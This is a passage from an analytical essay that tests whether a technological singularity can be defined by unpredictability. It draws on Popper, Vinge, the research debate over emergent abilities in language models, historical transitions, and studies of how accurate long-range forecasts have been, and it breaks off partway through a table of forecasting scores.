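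Conditional forecasts also remain possible. Popper's argument makes it harder to say whether the conditions will hold, but not what would follow if they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. He thought that the natural sciences mostly produce conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these. Popper accepted that economists could predict what would happen under specified conditions. Bostrom's track hypothesis, which ties the distant future to a superintelligence's values, is conditional in the same way.

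Critics also disagree about how many theories the argument applies to. *Historical Laws* objects that Popper defined historicism broadly enough to include practically every theory that takes history seriously. McDonough thinks the argument refutes Marx, who claimed to be doing science, but not Oswald Spengler, whose account of the decline of civilizations relied on intuition. Popper's premise does mention only rational or scientific methods, but this exception is of little help to forecasters, because nobody has reason to trust an intuition about the future until it has a record of success, and checking that record is itself a scientific method.

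### The argument applies to every century

Popper's argument therefore shows only that whenever knowledge is growing, people cannot state the content of future discoveries, and to that extent cannot predict what those discoveries will change. This was as true in 1500 and 1900 as it is now.

If the unknowability criterion requires this kind of unpredictability, every transition that depends on new knowledge meets it. A singularity would be unpredictable, but so would the spread of printing, and the criterion would not distinguish them. The rest of the definition, such as a requirement that superintelligence be present, would have to distinguish a singularity from other changes.

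Popper's argument might even apply less after a singularity than before it, because it depends on knowledge continuing to grow. If superintelligences quickly discovered nearly everything worth discovering, their later history would lack this source of unpredictability. Whether new discoveries can run out in this way is unclear, but the argument gives no reason to expect that the future will be hardest to predict after superintelligence arrives.

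Vinge could reply that he was never talking about ordinary discoveries. Over the past few thousand years, people have learned a great deal but kept much the same brains and basic desires, and forecasters could rely on that. After superintelligence, the minds making the discoveries would themselves be different. This reply is reasonable, since printing did not change people's minds in that way. But Vinge would be giving up Popper's argument and returning to the claim that greater intelligence makes the future unpredictable. He would also be distinguishing the singularity by the change in minds, which he had called its essence.

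### What if knowledge grew much faster?

Someone who wants to keep Popper's argument could revise it to say that new knowledge makes every period somewhat unpredictable, but a singularity is a period in which new knowledge arrives so much faster that people can hardly foresee anything.

A simple model shows what this would involve. Suppose that discoveries capable of overturning a certain kind of forecast arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance that a forecast for t years ahead escapes all of them is e^(−rt), and this chance falls to one half at:

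t = ln 2 ÷ r ≈ 0.69 ÷ r

| Average time between such discoveries | Time until a forecast has an even chance of having escaped them |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 35 years |
| 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 6 months | 4 months |

A change from the first row to the last would be enormous, and people living through it might well feel that they could no longer plan. But the future does not turn from predictable to unpredictable at any value of r. We could call the transition a singularity when the time in the right-hand column drops below one year, but we could equally choose five years or one month. The model would yield a definite date only if r became infinite, as in hyperbolic growth, which no real process can sustain.

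Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, also argue that the future will become harder to predict, but their reason is growing human control over nature rather than the speed of discovery. As technology advances, intelligent beings can affect more of the universe, and the things they can affect are less predictable than the things they can't. For example, astronomers in 1945 could forecast the return of Halley's Comet in 1986, and astronomers in 2020 could forecast its return in 2061. Both forecasts cover 41 years, and the later one is based on better instruments and theories. Yet Ćirković and Walker think we should have less confidence in the later one, because by 2061 many more countries and companies will be able to knock the comet off course. They mention a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions, a human version of Ismael's device, that has considered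 using a bomb to do this.

Ćirković and Walker say that the loss of predictability is a matter of degree, and they compare three ways of turning over cards from a deck. In the first, nobody ever reshuffles, so the same order repeats. In the second, someone reshuffles after every 52 cards, and in the third, someone puts the card back and reshuffles after every draw. They think our universe is moving from something like the unshuffled deck toward the others. A player with a perfect memory who has already seen the unshuffled deck once can name all 52 cards correctly. With a reshuffle after each full deck, she will name about 4.5 of every 52 on average, mostly near the end when few cards remain. With a reshuffle after every draw, she will average one, though she still knows that about a quarter of the cards will be hearts.

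It is also doubtful that control always makes things less predictable. A heated room has a more predictable temperature than the street outside, and a dam can make a river's flow steadier. If we know what the people in control want, their power can make the outcome easier to foresee. Ćirković and Walker's climate example better supports their case, because we don't know what people will choose. They report that projections of the climate in 2100 differ more between scenarios of how society will develop than between physical climate models.

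New knowledge can also improve forecasts, as it has for the weather, so faster discovery could make the future easier or harder to predict. Anyone who adopts the repair would have to say which forecasts should fail, and how badly.

The repaired definition also no longer depends on unpredictability. If a singularity is a period in which knowledge grows a hundred times faster than before, we could in principle identify one by measuring that growth, without asking whether anyone foresaw the results.

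A less arbitrary threshold would be the point at which new knowledge arrives faster than people can learn it, since this depends on the limits of human learning rather than on a number someone chose. But individuals have already passed that point, because nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of the scientific papers that appear each year. Humanity as a whole copes by dividing the work among specialists. A transition in which even the specialists fell behind would be new because of what people could no longer learn, however well they had predicted it.

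## Is a definition by unpredictability circular?

A definition is circular if it uses the word it is supposed to explain. "A singularity is a transition that people before it cannot predict" doesn't do this, so it is not circular in the strict sense. But people can still use it to argue in a circle. Asked why we can't foresee life after the singularity, someone might answer that if we could, the event would not be a singularity. This answer is true but explains nothing, much like the student doctor's claim in a Molière play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue."

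Critics can object that the unknowability criterion is empty in this way. They can also object that its supporters contradict themselves when they forecast a singularity, that one event could be a singularity for some people and not for others, and that a singularity would be better defined by whatever makes the future unpredictable.

### Does the definition make the claim empty?

If "singularity" means an event we can't see past, then "we cannot see past the singularity" is like "nobody can open a box that nobody can open." We learn nothing about the future from it. To meet the demand for separate premises and conclusions in Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Event Horizon school has to pick out the event without mentioning foresight and then argue that foresight will fail. The LessWrong entry on the event horizon thesis does the first part by starting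 from the arrival of superintelligence. A full argument might run:

1. Nobody can predict the detailed decisions of an agent much more intelligent than they are.
2. After a superintelligence arrives, most of what we care about will depend on the details of its decisions.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict most of what we care about after a superintelligence arrives.
4. By definition, a singularity is a transition after which nobody before it can predict most of what we care about.
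5. Therefore, the arrival of superintelligence will be a singularity.

Either premise could be false. Yampolskiy's proof gives some support to the first. Bostrom would reject the second, because he thinks the outcome depends mainly on a superintelligence's goals and not on how it pursues them. The definition comes in only at step 4, after the argument has reached its real conclusion, so deleting the last two steps would remove only a name.

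Keeping the steps apart also prevents a mistake with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it arrives, a 50 percent chance of having effects that nobody could have foreseen. Under the unknowability criterion, the chance of a singularity through superintelligence is then 40 percent. If she instead says a singularity has an 80 percent chance and adds that by definition we can't see past it, she has doubled her estimate of how likely foresight is to fail.

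The charge of emptiness is therefore a good objection to careless use of the definition, but a writer can avoid the objection by stating the definition and the thesis separately.

### Can anyone forecast something unpredictable?

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he wrote that the human era would end shortly afterwards. These predictions are hard to reconcile with the claim that the singularity is "completely unknowable."

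You can know without contradiction that you can't predict something. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may know that the draw is at eight o'clock on Saturday and that the machine will pick six numbers from 1 to 49. She also knows, because she understands how the machine works, that nobody can do better than chance at naming them. Vinge could likewise estimate the date of a singularity from trends in computer hardware, and then argue that forecasts of what follows will fail because superhuman minds differ from human ones.

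A supporter of the criterion can't consistently say that everything after the event is unpredictable. "We can predict nothing about the world after 2045" is itself a prediction about that world, because it implies that today's forecasts will prove no better than a simple reference forecast when checked. If it is correct, something about that world was predictable. Forecasting the date also implies a prediction about the world afterward, since a superintelligence that arrives in 2045 will probably still exist in 2046. The supporter therefore has to specify what will be unpredictable and exclude such facts.

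She must then make sure that her other beliefs don't imply a forecast of anything on her list. Suppose she says that nobody can give better than even odds on whether the world will use more electricity ten years after superintelligence than it does now. She is also 90 percent sure that superintelligences will run on electronic computers. If they do, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that electricity use will be higher. If they don't, she has no idea, so she says 50 percent. Together, these beliefs imply a 77 percent chance that electricity use will be higher (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). She must either give up one of them or take electricity off the list.

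Some of Vinge's 1998 replies to his commentators fail this test if we apply it to his strong claim. He told the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that superhumans would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind. He also told Nielsen he had once suggested that any goal humans could state might be attainable after a singularity, provided someone could objectively measure success, though he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions. These are sweeping claims about what follows a singularity, but they are compatible with his milder view that the future will be less knowable.

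Vinge warned that his conjectures were inconsistent when taken together, but defended this as natural for scenarios. That defense is fair as long as he gives none of them better odds than a simple reference would. A novelist can describe ten incompatible futures without forecasting any of them. But someone who calls the singularity unpredictable and also promises that it will be wonderful is forecasting whether people will be alive and happy afterwards, which is one of the first things anybody would want to predict.

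### A singularity for whom?

In *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments* (1948), the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that an event is predictable or unpredictable only relative to some body of information. An astronomer can predict a lunar eclipse from the laws of motion and optics together with the positions and speeds of the sun, moon and earth at some moment, but not from the laws alone. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that "Event E is unpredictable" is incomplete in much the same way as "Straight line l is parallel."

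If a singularity is defined partly by being unpredictable, the same event could be a singularity for the ignorant but not for the informed. Vinge conceded something close to this on the Extropians' email list on September 19, 1998, when he agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. Three days earlier, Michael Lorrey had gone further in a message that den Otter (1998) quoted on the list. Lorrey expected our imagination to grow along with our intelligence, so that the singularity would always lie in the future.

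Vinge replied to people who expected to keep up that talk of a horizon assumes the traveler remains the same person throughout, which a large or fast enough change makes doubtful. His example was a four-cell embryo that becomes a child. The change is so great that it seems wrong to call the child an enhanced embryo. If becoming superhuman is a similar change, the being who finds the new world perfectly clear may not be the person who began the change.

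This doesn't remove the relativity, because the new being is still an observer who understands. But Vinge conceded less than he seemed to, because the criterion concerns what people can predict before the transition. Someone who understands events as they happen may not have foreseen them.

A definition can be relative and still be useful. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, and vets can use the word "poisonous" without confusion because they know which animal they are treating. The criterion similarly needs to specify whose predictions matter, and the obvious choice is the best human forecasters with all the evidence available beforehand. A transition would then count as a singularity if these forecasters could not beat a simple reference forecast on a stated list of outcomes. It would not count merely because it confused someone who had never thought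 about the matter.

Fixing the observer also deals with the worry that an event could stop being a singularity as science improves, provided the definition includes a date. Two climbers reached the summit of Mount Everest in 1953, but it is still true that the mountain was unclimbed in 1950. Similarly, if the best forecasters of 2030 can't foresee some transition, no later discovery will change that. The transition might be a singularity relative to the forecasters of 2030 but not to those of 2040, who will have ten more years of evidence.

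We have to choose the best forecasters before the event. If 10,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about ten of them will get every answer right and may afterwards seem to have foreseen everything. Their earlier records would show whether they had any skill.

It also matters whether "best" refers to actual forecasters or possible ones. People can have all the evidence they need for decades before anyone draws the conclusion, as Nielsen's example of the quantum copying device showed. If a singularity is an event that actual forecasters fail to predict, an event could qualify because nobody tried hard enough to foresee it. If it has to be an event that no possible forecaster could predict from the same evidence, we could hardly ever tell whether an event qualified, because we would have to know that no untried method would have worked. The first version is more useful,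 provided we also require that capable people seriously tried to predict the event.

The most difficult choice is whether the forecasters may use machines. Banning machines would make the definition too broad, because people without computers are poor at predicting the weather several days ahead, yet nobody thinks next week's weather is beyond human foresight. But if the forecasters can use any machine that exists before superintelligence, they will probably have help from systems that are nearly superintelligent. Vinge's argument relies on a large gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the mind whose effects she is forecasting. A sudden leap to superintelligence would leave such a gap, but gradual progress might leave only a small one at each step. Whether superintelligence brought about a singularity would then depend partly on how gradually it arrived.

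These choices give the criterion a definite meaning, but they also make "singularity" relative to a forecaster and a forecast, unlike "earthquake", which names a kind of event. To be precise, one would have to say that something was a singularity for the best forecasters of 2030, using their machines to predict population and energy use ten years ahead.

### Would the cause make a better definition?

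The unpredictability presumably has a cause, such as superintelligence or very rapid change. We could define a singularity by that cause, then investigate whether it makes the future unpredictable. Eden's definition, which requires superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, is open to this objection. Eden explains the discontinuity partly by superintelligence, citing Sandberg's remark that a tiny gain in problem-solving ability and group coordination let humans leave the other apes far behind. If superintelligence always brings a discontinuity, requiring the discontinuity as well excludes nothing more. If it doesn't, the requirement excludes some cases, such as a superintelligence whose effects people foresaw, and we need a reason not to call them singularities.

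A defender of the criterion can reply that many useful words name an effect with several possible causes. Drought, war and high prices can each produce a famine, and we use one word for the result because we care about the mass hunger itself. Similarly, superintelligence, rapid discovery and chaotic markets might each leave us unable to predict the future, and for some purposes that inability might matter more than its cause.

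This is a good reason to have a term for a general loss of foresight, but a weaker reason to use "singularity" as that term. Starving people need food whatever caused the famine, but the right response to a loss of foresight depends much more on its cause. If events are moving too fast, updating forecasts often may help. In a chaotic system, better measurements let us predict slightly further ahead. If the cause is a superintelligence whose goals we don't know, we need to find out what they are. People who talk about the singularity also usually have a particular cause in mind, and would not use the word for an unpredictable plague.

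Doctors have often defined a disease by its effect and later replaced the definition. "Dropsy" once meant a swelling caused by fluid, which was a reasonable diagnosis when nobody could tell whether the heart or the kidneys were failing. Once doctors could tell, the names of the underlying diseases were more useful. Vinge named the cause of the singularity from the start, so he lacked the early doctors' reason for defining something by its effect. The redundancy objection is therefore the most damaging of the four, and the criterion withstands it only if it defines something broader than a singularity.

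### Emergence and black swans

Philosophers and scientists have tried to define other things by a failure of prediction, and some of these attempts have lasted better than others. The oldest concerns emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts seem to lack. In the 1920s, the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited powers of calculation. He thought it could work out the structure of ammonia from the properties of atoms, but not what ammonia would smell like. Because Broad in effect defined emergence by what an ideal observer could not predict, no improvement in human ability could stop the smell from being emergent.

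Hempel and Oppenheim held that emergence, like unpredictability, is relative to a body of information. If someone dips copper and zinc into sulfuric acid and joins them with a wire, a current flows. A chemist can predict this only with a theory that includes laws about batteries, so the current is emergent relative to a theory without those laws but not relative to one that has them. This definition is coherent, but it makes "emergent" a description of what a theory leaves out, and any example can stop counting as emergent when a better theory is found.

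In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) proposed a version that depends less on what anybody knows. A property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from facts about the system's parts but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, one pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to stabilize, which people discovered by running it. If there is no shortcut, a superintelligence would also have to run the pattern to find this out.

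If someone found a shortcut for a property we had thought weakly emergent, we would say we had been wrong, whereas under Hempel and Oppenheim's account the property really was emergent relative to the old theory. For this reason, Bedau classes his view among the objectivist approaches in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. Critics have objected that his view still concerns only our knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* answers them by adding the requirement that a pattern be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture it.

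The term "weak emergence" is still in use, though not always in the same sense. David Chalmers's *Varieties of Emergence* describes it as the most common notion of emergence in recent scientific discussion, but defines it by what is "unexpected" given the principles that govern the parts. This definition again depends on the observer, because observers differ in what they expect.

Nassim Taleb, by contrast, made the observer part of the idea. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he used the term for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explainable afterwards. He accepts that the same event can be a black swan for one observer and not for another. A turkey that a farmer has fed every day for a thousand days does not expect to be killed before Thanksgiving, but the butcher does. In 2020, Taleb insisted that the coronavirus pandemic was not a black swan, since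 he and others had warned of a pandemic.

The black swan is still a useful concept, even though what counts as one depends on the observer, because Taleb's advice is about the observer. He wants people to find out where they could be caught off guard, like the turkey, and to limit the harm a surprise could do. Claims about the singularity, by contrast, are usually about a particular event that will transform the world for everyone. People have also been expecting the singularity by name for decades, so it would not be a complete surprise, even if its details were.

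### The emergent abilities of language models

The closest recent parallel comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper infers from this definition that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. The definition itself mentions only which models have the ability. The inference is also limited, since some other method might succeed where simple extrapolation fails.

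*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts one of the best-known examples, in which models had to add three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, got 1 percent of the sums right. One with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mostly from the way researchers keep score. An answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability p^L. For answers of three digits, we can work backwards from the scores:

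| Parameters | Whole answers right | Implied chance of getting each digit right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The gain in whole-answer accuracy per doubling of model size grows from about 6 percentage points to about 19, while the gain in single-digit accuracy shrinks slightly, from about 19 points to 13. The calculation is rough, because errors are not really independent and some of the sums have four digits, but it shows how a fairly steady improvement can look like a sudden leap.

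Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When they rescored one family of models with the Brier score, its apparent leaps disappeared. Using a larger set of arithmetic questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to have no ability did better than chance.

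Wei and colleagues had noticed that small models were improving in ways the usual scores hid, but said this did not let anyone predict where the jump would come. Two years later, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labeled emergent. By comparing many more models, it found smooth S-shaped curves and could often forecast where performance would take off using only models that were barely better than chance. If unpredictability were the whole definition of emergence, these abilities would have stopped being emergent in 2024 without any change in the models.

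But the scoring explanation doesn't account for everything. Berti and colleagues point out that partial credit can be misleading. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. They also describe work by Du and others, who trained models of three sizes and found that jumps on two widely used tests persisted under the Brier score.

Some of the jumps are due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models many times from different random starting points and found that on some tasks the runs fell into two groups, successes and failures. As the models grew, the probability of success rose smoothly. Suppose it is 10 percent for a small model, 50 percent for a medium one and 90 percent for a large one. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has about an 81 percent chance of seeing a single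 jump from failure to success. That jump is as likely to come at the medium size as at the large one, so even someone who knew the probabilities exactly could not predict which it would be.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model during such a jump. They trained small models of five sizes, with ten runs per size. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every run at the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller models never learned the task. The models that learned it did so abruptly and at different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier parts of a text it draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns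 into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability.

This is much better evidence of a real change than a steep curve alone, though it comes from small models and simple tasks. It also fits the proposal in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) to reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a system reorganizes so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict its behavior. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by quantities such as pressure without following every molecule. On this view, an ability can be emergent even if it develops gradually and surprises no one. Emergence also makes prediction easier by giving us a simpler theory.

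As of November 2026, the dispute is only partly settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. They still don't know which changes in behavior reflect a change in a model's mechanisms. Berti and colleagues note that nobody has tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list for such a mechanism.

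The idea of emergent abilities has therefore held up better when researchers can identify something in the model that it refers to than when it is a claim about what nobody could foresee. A sudden jump in scores is now a reason to look inside the model for a cause. Similarly, if the best forecasters suddenly lost their skill, that could be a reason to look for superintelligence, but it would not be proof, because a chaotic market could have the same effect.

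## Were earlier great transitions foreseen?

We can test the unknowability criterion on past transitions by asking how deeply each one changed human life and whether anyone foresaw its effects. If deep changes usually came as surprises and shallow ones did not, unpredictability would be a useful sign of deep change, even if it made a poor definition. If people foresaw some deep changes and missed some shallow ones, unpredictability would not be useful even as a sign.

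### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the best case for the criterion. In a column for VoxEU, the historian E. A. Wrigley writes that it made exponential growth possible, with output doubling every half-century or less, yet the best-informed people of the time dismissed the idea. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo had good reason to reject it. Labor and capital could increase indefinitely, but land could not, and almost everything people made came from land. It supplied food, wool, leather, timber and the charcoal for smelting metal. To produce more, farmers had to take on worse land or work the same land harder, so wages and profits would eventually fall and stay low.

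Wrigley restates the argument in terms of energy. Before coal, people got nearly all their heat and power from plants, by burning wood or by feeding themselves and their animals. Plants capture less than 0.5 percent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them. If British ironmakers had kept using charcoal, they would have needed to cover the whole of Britain with woodland to match their output of the mid-nineteenth century. Coal removed this limit because it stores plant growth from a vast stretch of the past. The shares in this table come from Wrigley's figures for England and Wales:

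| Decade | Energy use (terajoules a year) | Share from coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65,130 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 230,850 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

Coal already supplied more than 60 percent of the country's energy when Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and about 80 percent when Ricardo published his *Principles* in 1817. Popper's argument doesn't explain their mistake, because the decisive discoveries had already been made. Londoners were burning coal in their fireplaces, and steam engines had been pumping water out of mines since 1712. Coal use per head had also been doubling roughly every half-century since Tudor times. Extending that trend might have produced a better forecast than Smith's theory did. But historians assembled these figures only recently, and a careful skeptic in 1776 would have asked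 how long the coal would last.

The economists had reason to expect growth to end, because earlier periods of growth had always come to a halt. In a passage quoted by Macfarlane, Wrigley says that until almost the middle of the nineteenth century it was still reasonable to fear that England's growth would end as Holland's had. Some historians also think that Smith and his successors saw the end of growth as so distant that they hardly meant it as a forecast. The assumption that growth had a necessary limit lasted a long time. Arenas Llopis (2025), in *La idea de “estado estacionario” en el pensamiento económico clásico*, also finds it in John Stuart Mill, whose main work on economics appeared in 1848.

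By then, according to Wrigley, Karl Marx and others of his generation could see that output was rising quickly and would probably keep rising, though they disagreed about where this would lead. So people failed to foresee the transition at its start, but some could partly foresee its course while it was still under way, before most of the world's people had felt its effects.

### Nuclear weapons

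In 1914, H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Physicists already knew that radioactive atoms contain a great deal of energy, but they didn't know how to release it quickly. In the novel, a scientist finds out how in 1933.

The physicist Leo Szilard had read the novel, and in September 1933 he worked out how such a release might happen. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each step of the reaction would be twice as large as the last. After 80 doublings, a single step would involve as many atoms as about half a kilogram of uranium contains. Szilard didn't know of an element that behaved like this, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. But he took the danger seriously enough to patent the idea and assign the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

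Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Birmingham, filled in the details in a memorandum to the British government in March 1940. They estimated that a bomb containing five kilograms of uranium-235 would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They also predicted that wind would spread radioactive material and kill civilians, that no shelter would give effective protection on a large scale, and that the best reply to an enemy with such a bomb would be to threaten to use one in return. They greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need; the one dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms. But five years before any such weapon existed, they had described its effects and the policy of deterrence that governments later adopted.

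This foresight was patchy. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in the same month that Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Wells expected an atomic war to lead to a world government, which has not happened. Still, under a definition that refers to the best forecasters, Frisch and Peierls must be counted, and they foresaw a good deal.

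A more serious doubt is whether nuclear weapons were a great transition, as industrialization was. They gave a few governments the power to destroy whole societies, but in peacetime they have changed most people's daily lives much less than factories and railways did. Anyone who thinks they don't qualify will not accept them as an example of a great transition that people foresaw.

### Farming, language and the fall of communism

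Farming and language changed human life at least as much as industry did, and as far as we know, nobody foresaw either. We can learn very little from this, because nobody could have stated a forecast before language existed, and the first farmers left no record of what they expected. The change to farming also took so many generations that perhaps no one ever saw more than a small part of it. Both transitions therefore meet the unknowability criterion trivially. If we also require that capable people seriously tried to predict the transition, neither qualifies. So the classification depends on whether there were any forecasters, which has nothing to do with how much farming or language changed people's lives.

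By contrast, most of the thousands of professional observers of communism did not foresee its fall. A few people had expected something similar. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in an essay published in 1970 whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, though he expected a war with China to bring it down. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran reports a poll, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, that asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes, but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The true share who had expected it was probably even lower, because people tend to exaggerate afterwards how much they knew.

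Kuran's explanation is that people who disliked the government pretended to support it, and each would protest openly only once enough others were doing so. In a group of ten, for example, one person might protest whatever anyone else does, while the others will join when the share protesting reaches 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. Only 10 percent are protesting at first, so nobody else joins. But if one of the two people waiting for 20 percent becomes slightly angrier and is now willing to join at 10, she joins, which brings in the other, then the person waiting for 30, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer who can't see these private thresholds can't tell a stable government from one that is about to fall, and neither can the protesters, who each know only their own.

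Hardly anyone would call the Soviet collapse a singularity. It changed the lives of hundreds of millions of people, but the states that replaced the Soviet Union had familiar kinds of elections, currencies, strongmen and border disputes. Unpredictability is therefore not sufficient for the sort of change Vinge had in mind. Nuclear weapons suggest that it isn't necessary either, but they are weaker evidence because people can dispute how deep that change was.

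Insisting that a deep change doesn't count if people foresaw it would make the status of the Industrial Revolution depend on what a few economists expected. If Smith had understood where coal and steam were leading, the mills, railways and crowded cities could have been the same, but the Industrial Revolution would no longer have qualified.

### Grading old lists of inventions

These examples can show that foresight sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, but not how often. Several researchers have therefore collected large numbers of old forecasts and counted how many came true.

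In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight experts rated every forecast for the review on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay." About 45 percent passed. The experts gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their lowest marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

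Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the claims on the list. If they gave each item a 90 percent chance and 45 percent came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Muehlhauser admits that their wording leaves some doubt about how confident they were, but argues that they were badly overconfident. They also gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one, so they must have thought the main list more probable than that.

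The Hudson Institute's forecasters mostly erred by expecting too much change. According to the economist John Kay's *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), anyone in 1966 who had extrapolated the recent pace of change would have expected far more than actually happened in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. For most of the list, the future was hard to predict because it turned out more like the present than the forecasters had imagined.

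Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributed this to computing's steady trend of rising performance and falling cost, which was already evident by 1967. The technology that was changing fastest was therefore also the easiest to forecast, which counts against the idea that rapid change alone makes the future unpredictable.

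Military forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti assessed 81 forecasts from five works of the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Most of the forecasts were for 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology had been fully tested, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world. Accuracy averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles. Kott and Perconti concluded that "the long-term future of technology is not unknowable." They repeated the figure, as 76 percent "or better," in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for NATO's staff college.

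*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. According to Kott and Perconti's summary of the study, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of those for eleven years or more.

The gap between 14 and 76 percent is probably mainly due to different definitions of success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30 percent of the lead time, so a technology forecast in 1980 for 2000 had to arrive between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti only required the technology to exist by the deadline, however early it arrived. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting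 when. People may be much better at predicting what will happen over twenty or thirty years than when it will happen.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same 30 percent rule to subjects beyond technology, such as population, energy and the economy. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team found 761 clear enough to assess, could check 435 of them and analyzed 423. Forecasts did better than uninformed guesses at every lead time, and those for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. Forecasts of the economy were the least accurate, and forecasts that extended trends beat those that relied on expert opinion.

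That is encouraging for long-range forecasters, but Muehlhauser (2019), who commissioned the work, was not convinced by its model of an uninformed guess. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much from any of these studies. The old forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check the results. Above all, we usually don't know how difficult the questions were. In 1980, for example, one report forecast a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, only about 4 percent above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and we would need to know how well a simple extrapolation did before giving the forecasters much credit.

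### Experts and world politics over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a better-designed but small test, in which he asked people in advance for probabilities on precise questions. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for periods of up to 25 years. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 people answered similar questions, along with 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or a region would break away.

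Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with a reference that always gave the actual frequency of change. The reference had an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that frequency beforehand. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Subject and lead time | Reference | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
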